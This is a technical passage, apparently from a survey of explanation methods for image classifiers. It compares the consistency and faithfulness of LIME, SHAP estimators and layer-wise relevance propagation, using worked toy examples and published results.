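| Text boxes plus 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 |
| Text boxes plus 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 |
| Text boxes plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

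The study concludes that regions should follow the structure of a document, but the number of regions seems to matter more for agreement between runs. The plain grid, which ignores the layout, has the highest correlation, and adding finer grid cells to the text boxes steadily lowers it. When the study varied the number of masks from 100 to 8,000, segmentations with many regions needed far more masks before their rankings settled.

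Part of this comes from using rank correlation, which covers every region, including the many whose coefficients are close to zero and whose order is mostly noise. A finer segmentation has more such regions, so its correlation can be low even if the top few regions stay the same.

Smaller superpixels also weaken the signal. If the shape in Garreau and Mardaoui's detector covers ten superpixels, each has a coefficient of only about 0.002 when all masks have equal weight. The standard error with 1,000 masks is also about 0.002, so superpixels that the detector depends on can easily rank below ones it doesn't use.

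The segmentation can also change between runs, because the quickshift program uses random numbers. Tan and colleagues fixed its seed so that every run had the same superpixels. The baseline also affects the list. When Tan and colleagues compared explanations with black, white, red, blue, yellow and mean-colour baselines, the average overlap of the top superpixel stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 masks. This disagreement comes from changing the baseline, so a larger sample does not necessarily reduce it.

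### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed. LIME then draws the same masks each time and returns the same explanation. For the four-patch image with K = 2, it might always report patches 2 and 4. The choice of patch 2 is still arbitrary, but someone who sees only this explanation can't tell.

Drawing more masks or averaging over runs reduces the noise. The average of ten runs with 1,000 masks each is about as precise as one run with 10,000, with a standard error of 0.005 in the four-patch image. Neither method breaks an exact tie. Keeping the separate lists and counting how often each region appears is more informative. Over 100 runs with K = 2, patch 4 would appear 100 times and each of the others about 33 times, which makes the tie visible. The user could then report all four patches or state that three of them are interchangeable.

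Zhou and colleagues use a statistical test to choose the number of samples. Their method, S-LIME, adds features to the explanation one at a time, each time taking the feature most correlated with the error that remains. Before it accepts a feature, it tests whether the lead over the runner-up is large enough to be likely to recur in a fresh sample. If not, it draws more samples and starts again. The new number is

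n' = n (Zα/Zp)²

where Zα is the test statistic that the chosen confidence level requires and Zp is the statistic observed so far. If the test requires 1.645 and the observed value is 0.5, S-LIME needs about eleven times as many samples.

This number can grow without limit when two features are equally important. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum, at which S-LIME selects features without further testing. Tan and colleagues also object to the large increase in computing time.

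DLIME, which Zafar and Khan (2019) proposed for medical diagnosis, avoids random sampling. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the case in question, and fits a linear model to the data in that cluster. On three medical datasets, Zafar and Khan explained one randomly chosen case ten times for each of two classifiers. The average Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) between LIME's explanations ranged from 9% to 58%. For DLIME it was zero, as expected without random sampling.

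That result doesn't show whether the linear model fits the classifier. Each of the three datasets had only two clusters, so the "neighbourhood" of a case could be a large part of the data. Zafar and Khan warn that a small dataset may produce poor clusters and less accurate explanations. They left images for later work. Unlike LIME for images, DLIME needs the training data, and applying it to images would be difficult because the superpixels of a new photograph have no counterparts in the training photographs.

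*ITL-LIME* (2025) likewise uses real data in place of random samples. On one tabular task, it reports an average overlap of 0.79 for LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME and 1 for its own method. These figures show that LIME's variation is avoidable, but they measure only whether repeated runs select the same features.

GLIME avoids the tiny weights by building the weighting into the sampling. It draws masks close to the full image more often and gives every copy the same weight. In the version closest to LIME, each superpixel stays on with probability 1/(1 + exp(-1/σ²)). Tan and colleagues prove that this version's coefficients approach LIME's as the sample grows, and they report stable explanations from only 200 to 400 masks.

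Tan and colleagues report an overlap of 0.998 for 1,024 masks at width 0.25, but this figure may be so high partly because the masks rarely alter the image. According to the formula, each superpixel stays on with a probability of about 0.9999999 at this width, so a run of 1,000 masks over 60 superpixels has less than a 1% chance of producing even one altered copy. Without altered copies, all coefficients are zero, and a program that always sorts ties the same way returns the same list every time. At width 0.5, where the formula produces plenty of altered copies, the reported overlap is only 0.772. Because this version approaches LIME's own coefficients, it also keeps any exact ties.

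Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random changes to the image and needs no baseline. It therefore gives a local attribution, which measures something different from LIME's attribution. In the four-patch image, small enough changes give coefficients of 1 for patches 1 to 3 and 0.5 for patch 4, so the three-way tie remains.

### Repeatable explanations can still be unfaithful

For the four-patch image with K = 1 and equally weighted masks, the explanation is patch 4 on every run. Yet removing patch 4 lowers the score less than removing any other patch, and the explanation omits the three patches that together produce two thirds of the score.

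In one of their 2019 experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on generated data for which they knew the important features. The data had eight features, and a decision tree divided it into six groups. Within each group, the label depended on a different set of three features. They trained a random forest on the data and used LIME to explain one point from each group 100 times. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the three features that the tree used to divide the data and missed those that mattered within the group. When they drew samples ten times closer to one of the points, LIME recovered much of the correct answer.

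This result weakens one of their own conclusions. They also used LIME to explain a random forest that imitates COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They considered the explanations trustworthy because LIME selected the same features, including race and age, for two different defendants, with little variation between runs. But their generated data show that LIME can repeatedly select the same features for the wrong reason. Removing or changing race and age in the model's input would test the explanations more directly.

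Many scans in the document study carry identification codes that reveal the document's class, and earlier research had shown that classifiers rely on these codes. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 scans. LIME with SLIC superpixels ranked it among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC's rank correlation between runs was fairly high, at 0.792, so repeating the explanation would not have revealed that it had missed the code. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* attributes the low rankings to coarse superpixels that merge the small code with its surroundings.

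Lindl and colleagues also found that more repeatable explanations were not necessarily better when they changed the baseline. Their method fills the gaps in altered copies of the image with realistic content instead of the superpixel's mean colour. Its agreement between runs was slightly lower than LIME's (0.852 against 0.889), probably because the content that fills a gap depends on which other superpixels are missing. But it did better on a test that crops the image to the highlighted area and checks how well the classifier still recognises it. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, their method ranked the plaster first, while LIME did not with any of eight simple ways of filling the gaps, including its default. The network's gradients also suggested that the plaster influenced the prediction.

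## How SHAP divides a prediction among pixels

SHAP requires its attributions to add up to the difference in score between the blank image and the full one, whereas LIME's coefficients don't have to. It treats the features as players in a game who have earned the score together, and assigns each one its Shapley value, a share that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953.

### The Shapley value

Start with the baseline image and switch on the features one at a time in a random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in score at the moment it comes on. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

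φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (d - |S| - 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) - v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are on. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come on before i. (The general formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem counts i as part of the set but keeps the same factorials, which leaves the weight of the full image undefined. The version here matches the one they give for an older method, Shapley regression values.)

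In the four-patch image, patch 4 adds 0.5 in every order, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Patch 1 adds 1 if patches 2 and 3 are already on, and otherwise adds nothing. Only two sets contribute to its Shapley value: {2, 3}, with a weight of 1/12, and {2, 3, 4}, with a weight of 1/4. Its value is therefore 1/3, and patches 2 and 3 have the same value by symmetry. The four attributions add up to 1.5.

In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) express the same quantity as the marginal contributions averaged first over all sets of each size, then over the sizes. For patch 1, the average is 0 when zero or one other patch is on, 1/3 when two are on, and 1 when three are on. The mean over the four sizes is again 1/3.

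A feature's Shapley value can differ from the drop in score when only that feature is removed. For example, removing patch 1 from the full image lowers the score by 1, which is three times the patch's Shapley value.

### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley values have several properties that their supporters consider necessary for a fair division:

- Completeness: the attributions account for the whole difference in score.
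- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the image gets nothing.
- Monotonicity: a feature whose marginal contributions don't fall doesn't lose credit.
- Symmetry: two features that always contribute equally get equal attributions.

Lundberg and Lee claim that the first three determine the Shapley value uniquely among methods that explain a score as a sum of feature effects, and they consider symmetry redundant. The four-patch image provides a counterexample. Always switching on the patches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives attributions of 0, 0, 1 and 0.5. These add up to 1.5, and they satisfy monotonicity because each is one of the patch's marginal contributions. Only symmetry rules them out. Chen and colleagues include symmetry in their list of axioms under the name "equal contributions".

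With symmetry added, the uniqueness result is a strong argument for SHAP, but it applies only after someone defines v(S). It also doesn't show that these are the right axioms. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and others that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. In one task, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group received as many dollars as its best score. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. The second man gets a share because his 4 would have earned the group money without the first man's 5. In the other task, a sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone but 2 with both. The most common answers, from 52 people in the first task and 30 in the second, agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that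 passes differences from a reference input backwards through a network. Participants knew the exact rule in both tasks, so the result supports the axioms as a description of fairness but provides little evidence about explanations of a network whose rule nobody knows.

### Why nobody computes it exactly for 784 pixels

The formula requires the score for every set of features. Four patches have 16 sets, and 20 superpixels have about a million, which is feasible for a small network. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so it has 2^784 sets, or about 10^236. Even a coarse grid of 64 patches would take more than half a million years at a million images per second.

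Practical methods therefore estimate the values. The oldest approach averages over a random sample of orders instead of using all of them. In the four-patch image, each order gives the whole point to one of patches 1 to 3 and nothing to the other two. The attributions add up to 1.5 in every order, so their average does too, as long as all features share the same orders. The version that Lundberg and Lee describe samples orders separately for each feature, so its total is only approximately right.

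### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the attributions together with a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression returns exact Shapley values if it includes every mask, uses squared error without a penalty, and weights each mask by

π(z) = (d - 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d - k)]

where k is the number of features that are on and C(d, k) is the number of masks with k features on. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d. In practice, this means that the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly on the blank and full images, which guarantees completeness.

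The table compares these weights with LIME's default weights for the four-patch image.

| Patches on | Number of masks | KernelSHAP weight | LIME weight (ν = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.0003 |

LIME gives masked images less weight the further they are from the full image, whereas KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, so an image with exactly one superpixel on counts as much as an image with exactly one off. With 60 superpixels, these two kinds of image together carry about 22% of KernelSHAP's finite weight, but LIME's default sampling almost never produces them. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's kernel as a heuristic choice and show that it does not generally give Shapley values, so LIME loses completeness, monotonicity or both.

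KernelSHAP has to sample masks when there are too many to evaluate. The regression still enforces completeness, so a correct total doesn't show that a run used enough masks, and the individual attributions can be far off. Suppose a run on the four-patch image used only the four masks with one patch off, along with the full and blank images. The regression would return 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These add up to the correct total of 1.5, but patch 4 gets 0 even though it adds 0.5 in every combination.

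### Estimators that use the structure of images or networks

Neighbouring pixels tend to interact more than distant ones, and Chen and colleagues use this to reduce the number of model evaluations. Their L-Shapley method computes a pixel's Shapley value within a small neighbourhood, with all pixels outside it switched off. If the neighbourhood is the pixel and its four direct neighbours, an MNIST digit needs at most about 25,000 evaluations. A second version, C-Shapley, needs fewer because it skips disconnected sets of pixels. Chen and colleagues prove that L-Shapley's expected error is at most 4ε, where ε bounds how strongly a pixel depends statistically on pixels outside its neighbourhood.

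The error can be large when an interaction extends beyond a patch's direct neighbours. If the four patches form a square, with 1 and 2 above 3 and 4, only patch 1 has both of its partners as direct neighbours, so L-Shapley gives 1/3, 0, 0 and 0.5. These values add up to 0.83, so they violate completeness as well as symmetry.

Partition SHAP, which the SHAP package offers for images, groups the pixels into a hierarchy. It divides the image into two parts, shares the score between them, then divides each part again. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that counts only the orders that keep each group together. If patches 1 and 2 form one group and patches 3 and 4 the other, the attributions are 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. Patch 3 gets twice as much as patch 1 only because it shares a group with patch 4. Completeness and monotonicity still hold, but symmetry holds only for patches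 in the same position in the hierarchy. A fixed hierarchy involves no random draws, so repeated runs agree exactly. If the program reaches its limit on evaluations before reaching single pixels, it divides each remaining group's credit evenly among its pixels.

DeepSHAP needs access to the network's layers. It calculates SHAP values for each small component, such as a single ReLU, then uses the chain rule to combine them backwards through the network. Lundberg and Lee derived it from DeepLIFT and treat the combining step as a linear approximation. In the four-patch classifier, the input to the ReLU rises from -2 on the blank image to 1 on the full image, and its output rises from 0 to 1. DeepSHAP therefore gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1/3, so patches 1 to 3 receive 1/3 each, which happens to be correct.

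DeepSHAP goes wrong for a two-patch classifier with unequal weights, f = ReLU(2p1 + p2 - 2). This classifier gives 1 when both patches are on and 0 otherwise, so both Shapley values are 1/2. The multiplier is again 1/3, but DeepSHAP also multiplies by the weights and returns 2/3 and 1/3. These values satisfy completeness but not symmetry.

GradientSHAP uses the network's gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. It randomly picks a background image and a point on the straight line between that image and the one to explain. It then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the two images, repeats this many times and averages the results. This average approaches the average of Integrated Gradients over the background images, which generally differs from the Shapley value. For the two-patch classifier with a black background, it approaches 2/3 and 1/3,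 like DeepSHAP.

For the four-patch image, the gradient for patches 1 to 3 is 1 on the last third of the line and 0 before it. Each draw therefore gives all three patches 1 or all three 0, so their attributions are equal in every run. With 50 draws, the sum of all four attributions varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 around 1.5, so completeness holds only on average.

The table lists what each method approaches with unlimited samples and a black baseline, for both classifiers.

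| Estimator | Four patches | Two patches | Completeness in one run | Randomness with a fixed background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | exact if features share the orders | sampled orders |
| KernelSHAP | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | exact | sampled masks |
| Partition SHAP | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | exact | none |
| DeepSHAP | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | exact | none |
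| GradientSHAP | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | approximate | points on the line |

### How the baseline changes the answer

SHAP gives zero attribution to any pixel that is already at its baseline value. Suppose a classifier recognises a scanned letter by its black strokes on white paper. If the baseline is black, replacing an ink pixel with the baseline leaves the image unchanged, so the pixel's marginal contribution is zero for every set of other pixels, and its Shapley value is zero too. All the attribution goes to the white paper. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as w(x - E[x]), the weight times the pixel's difference from its average value. The average is the baseline here, so a pixel at its average gets zero attribution however large its weight.

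MNIST usually stores digits as white strokes on black, so a SHAP map with a black baseline can give credit only to the strokes. It can't credit the black gap at the top of an open 4, even though that gap helps to distinguish the digit from a 9.

A different baseline can also reverse a ranking. If the baseline for the four-patch image is grey (0.5) instead of black, the blank image has a score of 0.25 and the difference to explain falls to 1.25. Patches 1 to 3 still get 1/3 each, but patch 4 gets only 0.25. Patch 4 therefore ranks first with a black baseline and last with a grey one, for the same classifier and image. Both sets of attributions are exact and satisfy all the axioms.

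In Shapley-based attribution, the value function defines the score when features are absent. Sarpong and Commey consider it often the most consequential choice in the method. It also affects tests of faithfulness, since many of them replace pixels with a baseline.

### Masked images and the training data

Like LIME, SHAP mostly runs the network on images unlike any in the training data, and training does little to constrain the network's outputs for them. A Shapley value averages over thousands of such outputs, so it can reflect how the network responds to grey patches as much as how it uses the object.

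The SHAP paper's definition would avoid this. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, which means averaging over realistic images that contain the visible part. They then simplify the calculation with two assumptions. If the features are independent, the missing pixels can come from any image, whatever the visible pixels show. If the model is also linear, the missing pixels can be taken from a single average image. Neither assumption holds for a neural network that classifies photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related and the network is not linear.

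An alternative to a single fill colour is a sample of background images. For each set S, the program fills the missing pixels from each background image in turn and averages the scores. This avoids giving zero credit to every black pixel. The filled images are still unnatural, since the left half of a 4 might sit next to the right half of an 8. The method also needs more computation. With 1,000 masks and 100 background images, it takes 100,000 evaluations instead of 1,000. Chen and colleagues therefore use a single reference, which for images is the average pixel strength.

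Sampling the background images also adds randomness. Suppose half of the available backgrounds for the four-patch image are black and half are grey. Patch 4's attribution then averages 0.375, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 when ten backgrounds are chosen at random. Drawing more masks doesn't reduce this variation. Each result is still complete, but relative to the average score of its own background sample.

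The other approach keeps the conditional definition and estimates it, for example with a model that generates plausible content for the missing region. Sarpong and Commey note that this keeps the images close to the data but requires estimating high-dimensional conditional expectations. Any error in the generative model also affects the explanation.

Even a perfect conditional version can give credit to a patch that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.5 p4, so it ignores patch 3, but in the training data patches 3 and 4 are always both on or both off, each half of the time. Knowing that either patch is on raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5, so conditional SHAP gives each of them 0.125. If missing patches are filled in independently, patch 4 gets 0.25 and patch 3 gets 0. The conditional value describes what patch 3 reveals about the score, but it is wrong as an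 account of how the classifier responds to changes in its input, because changing patch 3 alone has no effect. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions of v(S) agree only when the features are independent.

### How large the sampling error is

In each random order, patch 1 of the four-patch image receives 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its average over m orders has a standard error of 0.47/√m. This is 0.15 for ten orders, 0.047 for 100 and 0.015 for 1,000. With ten orders, one of patches 1 to 3 ranks above patch 4 in about 23% of runs. With 100, this happens in fewer than one run in a thousand. Patch 4 has no error because it adds the same amount in every order. Sampling noise comes from interactions between features, as it does in LIME.

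Drawing more orders doesn't break the tie among patches 1, 2 and 3, so the top two patches can change from run to run, as they can with LIME. The separation measure that Conti and colleagues proposed in 2026 reveals the tie, because patches 1 and 2 have a separation of 0 however many orders the program draws. After 1,000 orders, two attributions with a standard error of 0.015 each have to be about 0.06 apart to be almost completely separated. Including this measure or the standard errors with a SHAP map shows which parts of the ranking could change with a new seed.

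Lundberg and Lee compared estimators on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. They explained one input for each tree and repeated each estimate 200 times for every sample size. KernelSHAP, with an added penalty that favours few features, needed fewer model evaluations to reach accurate values than sampling feature orders. LIME's values could differ clearly from the Shapley values because LIME estimates a different quantity. The comparison shows the attribution of only one feature in each tree, so it doesn't establish how many samples an image network needs. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples per explanation for MNIST digits. Chen and colleagues warn that sampling-based estimates can have high variance when samples per input are limited, and that models with many features may need impractically many.

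### Is SHAP more consistent than LIME?

Whether SHAP is more consistent than LIME depends on the SHAP estimator. With a fixed background, partition SHAP and DeepSHAP return the same map on every run, so LIME can't be more consistent. KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and estimators that sample feature orders return maps that vary from run to run, so how they compare with LIME depends on the number of evaluations and how each method draws its samples.

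Even within a single explanation, SHAP can be noisier than LIME for some patches and less noisy for others. In the four-patch image, LIME with equally weighted masks has a standard error of 0.016 for every patch after 1,000 evaluations. The same number of evaluations covers about 333 random orders for SHAP, because each order needs three partly masked images. SHAP's standard error is then 0.026 for patches 1 to 3 and zero for patch 4.

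In *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on images. They trained an EfficientNet-B2 network on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits). Test accuracy ranged from 82% to 95%. They divided each image into 64 square patches, replaced removed patches with grey, allowed 800 evaluations per explanation, and explained each image five times. "Global SHAP" used masks that kept anywhere from nearly all the patches to almost none, while "local SHAP" used only masks that kept nearly all of them. The names refer to this range of masks, and both versions explain single images. They ran LIME with kernel widths σ from 2 to 8.

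They measured run-to-run consistency, which they call robustness, as the average cosine similarity between explanations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two explanations are proportional, and a second version of the measure also lowers the score when their sizes differ. The SHAP methods did best, and LIME became less consistent as σ grew. However, significance tests found no clear difference between local SHAP and LIME with σ = 3 on CIFAR-100 (p = 0.06) or Fashion-MNIST (p = 0.54). In separate runs of LIME with 36 to 144 patches and 100 to 800 evaluations, more patches reduced its consistency and more evaluations increased it.

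Sevillano-García and colleagues nevertheless prefer LIME for images. They say SHAP is consistent because its neighbourhood is so small that different runs use almost the same masks. In another test, they removed the patches with the highest attributions until the surrogate predicted a different class, then compared its probabilities with the network's. Local SHAP did clearly worse than LIME, and global SHAP slightly worse. Global SHAP also spread its attributions over more patches, which they think happens because it uses nearly grey images that contain little information. The one-patch-off regression above would return 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the four patches every time, which shows how local SHAP could be consistent but wrong.

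Their implementations differ from the usual ones in ways that limit both conclusions. They fit SHAP by ridge regression and draw masks using a formula that avoids infinite weights. Under that formula, about 11% of global SHAP's copies are the untouched image and another 11% are entirely grey. On the full image, a surrogate that had to match the network would score exactly 1 on their measure of agreement. Both SHAP versions scored only about as well as LIME with σ between 2 and 4, so these versions seem to lack completeness, the property that SHAP is supposed to guarantee.

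Their LIME is also unusually local. It draws the number of patches to hide from an exponential distribution and hides an average of about 1.5 of the 64 patches at σ = 2 and 7.5 at σ = 8, while the public LIME package hides about 32.

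## How layer-wise relevance propagation passes a score back to the pixels

LRP runs the network once, on the original image, and then works backwards from the score to the pixels using the weights and the output of every unit, so it needs access to the inside of the network. LIME and most SHAP estimators instead work from the classifier's scores on hundreds of altered images. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP.

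### The backward pass

LRP begins by giving the output unit for the chosen class a relevance equal to its score. That unit divides its relevance among the units in the layer below, those units divide theirs in turn, and so on down to the pixels. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from above. If no relevance is lost along the way, the relevance in every layer adds up to the score, a property called conservation.

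Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints, so any way of dividing the relevance that meets them counts as LRP. They also show that conservation alone permits misleading maps. Suppose a linear classifier adds 3 for one feature and -1 for another, which gives a score of 2. Splitting the score in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms gives the features relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, but the second feature gets positive relevance even though it counted against the class.

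Their basic rule instead follows the contributions in the forward pass. Unit i, with output x_i, contributes z_ij = x_i w_ij to unit j, where w_ij is the weight between them. Unit j's total, z_j, is the sum of these contributions and its constant, the bias. On the way back, unit i receives

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j.

The four-patch classifier can be written as a small network. Unit A computes ReLU(p1 + p2 + p3 - 2), unit B passes on p4, and the output is A + 0.5 B. For the full image, A and B are both 1, so they receive relevances of 1 and 0.5. A's total of 1 is the sum of three contributions of 1 and a bias of -2. Each of patches 1 to 3 therefore receives 1/1 × 1 = 1, the bias receives -2, and patch 4 receives 0.5.

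The map's values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5. The total equals the score of 1.5 only if the bias's -2 is included, so the map lacks completeness. Bach and colleagues mention that the bias's share can go back to the inputs. Dividing the -2 equally among the three patches with a value of 1 lowers each to 1/3, and leaving the bias out of z_j gives the same result. How the code handles the bias therefore changes the attribution of these three patches by a factor of three.

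### What each rule is for

The basic rule produces huge numbers when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and -4.99, its total is 0.01, and the rule multiplies its relevance by 500 for one input and by -499 for the other. The epsilon rule adds a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero:

R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε sign(z_j)) × R_j

With ε = 0.1, the factors fall to about 45 and -45. The constant ε also absorbs some relevance, and nearly all of it when ε is very large.

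The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

R(i←j) = (α z_ij⁺ / Σ z⁺ - β z_ij⁻ / Σ z⁻) × R_j, with α - β = 1

z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative contributions to unit j, and each sum runs over all of them. (Bach and colleagues give β the opposite sign, so their α and β add up to 1.) With α = 2 and β = 1, the unit above passes on 2 times its relevance through its positive contributions and -1 times through its negative ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, known as the z⁺ rule, it passes on all its relevance through the positive contributions. The formula assumes that a unit has contributions of both signs. If it has no negative ones, α = 2 doubles the relevance unless the code handles this case separately.

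The gamma rule favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones:

R(i←j) = (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / Σ (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) × R_j

It equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows.

All these rules give zero relevance to a pixel whose value is zero, since it contributes nothing to any unit. Bach and colleagues point out that LRP needs no second image for comparison, but zero still acts much like SHAP's black baseline, so the black gap in an open 4 again gets no credit. The zB rule, which is meant for the input layer, takes the range of possible pixel values into account. It replaces z_ij with

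x_i w_ij - l w_ij⁺ - h w_ij⁻

where l and h are the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a black pixel with a weight of -1 now counts as 1, so it can get credit for being dark.

The table shows the rules applied to the first layer of the four-patch network, with the bias counted as a contribution. The alpha-beta row uses that rule only at unit A, which has contributions of both signs.

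| Rule | Patches 1 to 3, each | Patch 4 | Bias | Sum over patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with tiny ε | 1 | 0.5 | -2 | 3.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.5 | -1.14 | 2.64 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | -1 | 2.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 2 |
| z⁺ | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Patch 4 ranks last under the epsilon rule and first under the z⁺ rule, and all four patches tie under the gamma rule with γ = 1. The epsilon rule gives each patch the drop in score from removing only that patch from the full image. The z⁺ rule gives the Shapley values here, but only by coincidence. For the two-patch classifier in the previous section, ReLU(2p1 + p2 - 2), it gives 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

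### Composite rules

Most users combine several rules. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) explains that the basic rule usually gives a noisy map when applied to the whole network, so people generally keep it for the upper layers. Those layers have fewer units, and each is more closely tied to particular classes. The convolutional layers below apply the same small filters all over the image and produce many contributions that nearly cancel, so rules that favour positive contributions work better there.

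In 2019, Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a composite of this kind that others describe as "best practice". According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), it uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole layer below, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. An extended version adds a "flat" rule, which divides relevance equally among the inputs, in the lowest layers. But *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) cites the same work for a composite of the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and zB near the input. A study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, uses alpha-beta in the convolutional layers and epsilon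 in the classification layer, with ε = 1. An ε that large would halve every attribution in the first layer of the four-patch network.

The name "LRP", or even "composite LRP", is therefore not enough to reproduce a map. No single rule is best for every network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

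A test with known answers gave a different ranking of the rules. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) trained networks on artificial graphs in which only certain nodes carried the signal. When those nodes formed a clear structure, the epsilon and gamma rules placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on them and consistently beat the alpha-beta and z⁺ rules. When the signal was very sparse, every rule placed only 17% to 23% of the relevance on the right nodes. The ranking may not carry over to image classifiers, since these networks were trained on graphs, but the experiment shows that the choice of rule can matter a great deal for the same trained network.

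### Epsilon-LRP and gradient times input

In a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, the epsilon rule gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. Ancona and colleagues prove this by working backward from the output.

1. At the output, the relevance is the score itself, which is the unit's output times a rate of 1.
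2. Suppose that in some layer, the relevance of each unit j is its output x_j times the rate g_j at which the score changes with x_j. The epsilon rule then passes x_i w_ij × (x_j / z_j) × g_j to unit i.
3. For an active ReLU, x_j equals z_j, so the ratio x_j / z_j is 1. For an inactive one it is 0. These are exactly the slopes of the ReLU.
4. Adding up the shares from all units j therefore gives x_i times the sum of w_ij × slope × g_j. By the chain rule, that sum is the rate at which the score changes with x_i, so the claim also holds for the layer below.

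The proof assumes that ε is small enough to ignore and that z_j includes the bias. In the four-patch image, the gradient is 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 and every patch has the value 1, so gradient times input matches the epsilon row of the table. If the program leaves out the bias, patches 1 to 3 get 1/3 and the epsilon row no longer matches gradient times input.

With other nonlinear functions, the ratio of a unit's output to its total input can differ greatly from the slope. For example, the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, gives about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50 while the slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP gave no meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid units or softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. They suspect that such large ratios are the cause. In their examples, the relevance was concentrated on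 a few pixels.

Because of this equivalence, ordinary gradient code can compute epsilon-LRP. However, a study that lists "LRP" and "gradient times input" as separate methods for a ReLU network may be testing one method twice, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that either is right. A poor result for LRP computed this way also applies only to the epsilon rule with the bias included, not to the gamma rule, the z⁺ rule or a composite. Ancona and colleagues state that they leave the alternative rules out of their analysis.

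"Shattered" gradients help explain why the basic rule gives noisy maps. These gradients vary strongly over very short distances in deep networks, according to earlier work cited in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025). Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP both inherit this noise.

### Exact repetition

LRP with fixed rules uses no random numbers, so repeated runs on the same image give identical explanations, and measuring this consistency reveals nothing about the network. Every row of the four-patch table would repeat exactly, even though the rows differ on which patch matters most. Removing patches is more informative. Removing patch 1 lowers the score by 1, as the epsilon row predicts, while the z⁺ row predicts a drop of 0.33. Removing patches 1 to 3 together still lowers the score by only 1, which matches the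 z⁺ row but not the drop of 3 predicted by the epsilon row.

### The parameter-randomisation test

Another way to check a map is to change the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and recompute the map. They then do the same with the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remain. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on those weights. Some popular methods failed this test, including guided backpropagation, a modified gradient whose maps largely outline the edges in the picture.

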